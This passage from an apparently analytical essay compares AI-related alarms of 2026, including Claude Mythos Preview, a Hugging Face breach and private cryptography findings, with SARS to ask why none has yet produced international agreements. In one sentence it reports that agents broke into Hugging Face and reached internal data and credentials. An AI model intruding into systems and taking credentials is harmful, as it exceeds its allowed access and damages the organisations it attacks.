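The public warnings were confusing. On 30 November Anthropic had announced a separate finding, a theoretical attack on encryption designed to resist quantum computers, which independent cryptographers considered impractical. Two days later the NSA issued its urgent advice, but it and two other US offices also said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) says the mixed messages left even cybersecurity experts struggling to judge the danger. In a post that Tsai quotes, Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, told people not to underestimate it. Prince had been briefed, but his company also sells internet security. *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (Johnson, 2026) treats the companies' later statement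 as strong evidence that no collapse was imminent.

The episode also shows a problem for the incident channel. A weakness in widely used cryptography endangers both China and the United States, so it is the kind of shared vulnerability Sun had in mind. But Anthropic mentions telling only the US government, which had an obvious reason to keep the details from China. China might have used them to read American messages before anyone could replace the encryption. During SARS, by contrast, a laboratory that identified the virus helped every country by publishing the result.

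### Alarm without shared losses

The table applies the tests used for SARS to the main pairs of event and response.

| Event | Response | Planned already? | Who connects them? | What did it add? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Trump and Xi discuss an AI dialogue, May | Unclear | No clear link | Nothing formal |
| Hugging Face breach, July | State attorneys general write to OpenAI, August | No | The attorneys general | A demand to keep records |
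| Hugging Face breach, July | US-China dialogue and channel, September | The dialogue had been discussed | No direct link, only calls for common standards | A promise to talk and to exchange warnings |
| Hugging Face breach, July | White House accord, September | Unclear | Reporters cite public fears in general | Voluntary outside audits |
| Cryptographic weaknesses, reported privately | NSA advice, 2 December | Yes | The NSA and both companies | More urgency and a list of methods to remove |

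The links between shocks and responses are strongest for steps that one government could take alone. This may be partly because little time has passed. The cryptography warnings are only days old, and the revision of the International Health Regulations took two more years after SARS. Domestic agencies can also act faster than diplomats. Still, no AI warning shot has yet clearly led to a treaty.

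One likely reason is that the damage has been small. The alarm over Mythos was entirely about its capabilities. The agents that broke into Hugging Face reached internal data and credentials, which was serious for the company but barely noticeable to anyone else. The cryptography findings have so far cost money mainly through fear. Caputo and colleagues report that Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies plunged while shares in cybersecurity firms soared, and they quote an unnamed US official's assurance that "bank accounts are not being drained".

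Fear also caused most of the economic damage from SARS, so a market fall without an attack is worth comparing with it. But the 2003 losses hit airlines, hotels and shops in particular cities, and the owners of these businesses could demand help from a government. Cryptocurrency holders live all over the world, and many politicians would say that these investors knew the risks.

No AI event up to early December 2026 has imposed visible costs on several powerful states at once. The closest example is the cost of replacing encryption, which governments and companies in every advanced economy may have to pay sooner than they expected. They had planned to pay most of it anyway, and it will look like an ordinary technology expense.

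Greater harm from these weaknesses might not be visible either. The NSA warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information, hoping to read it later. A state that read another's secrets would try to hide the fact, and the victim might not find out for years.
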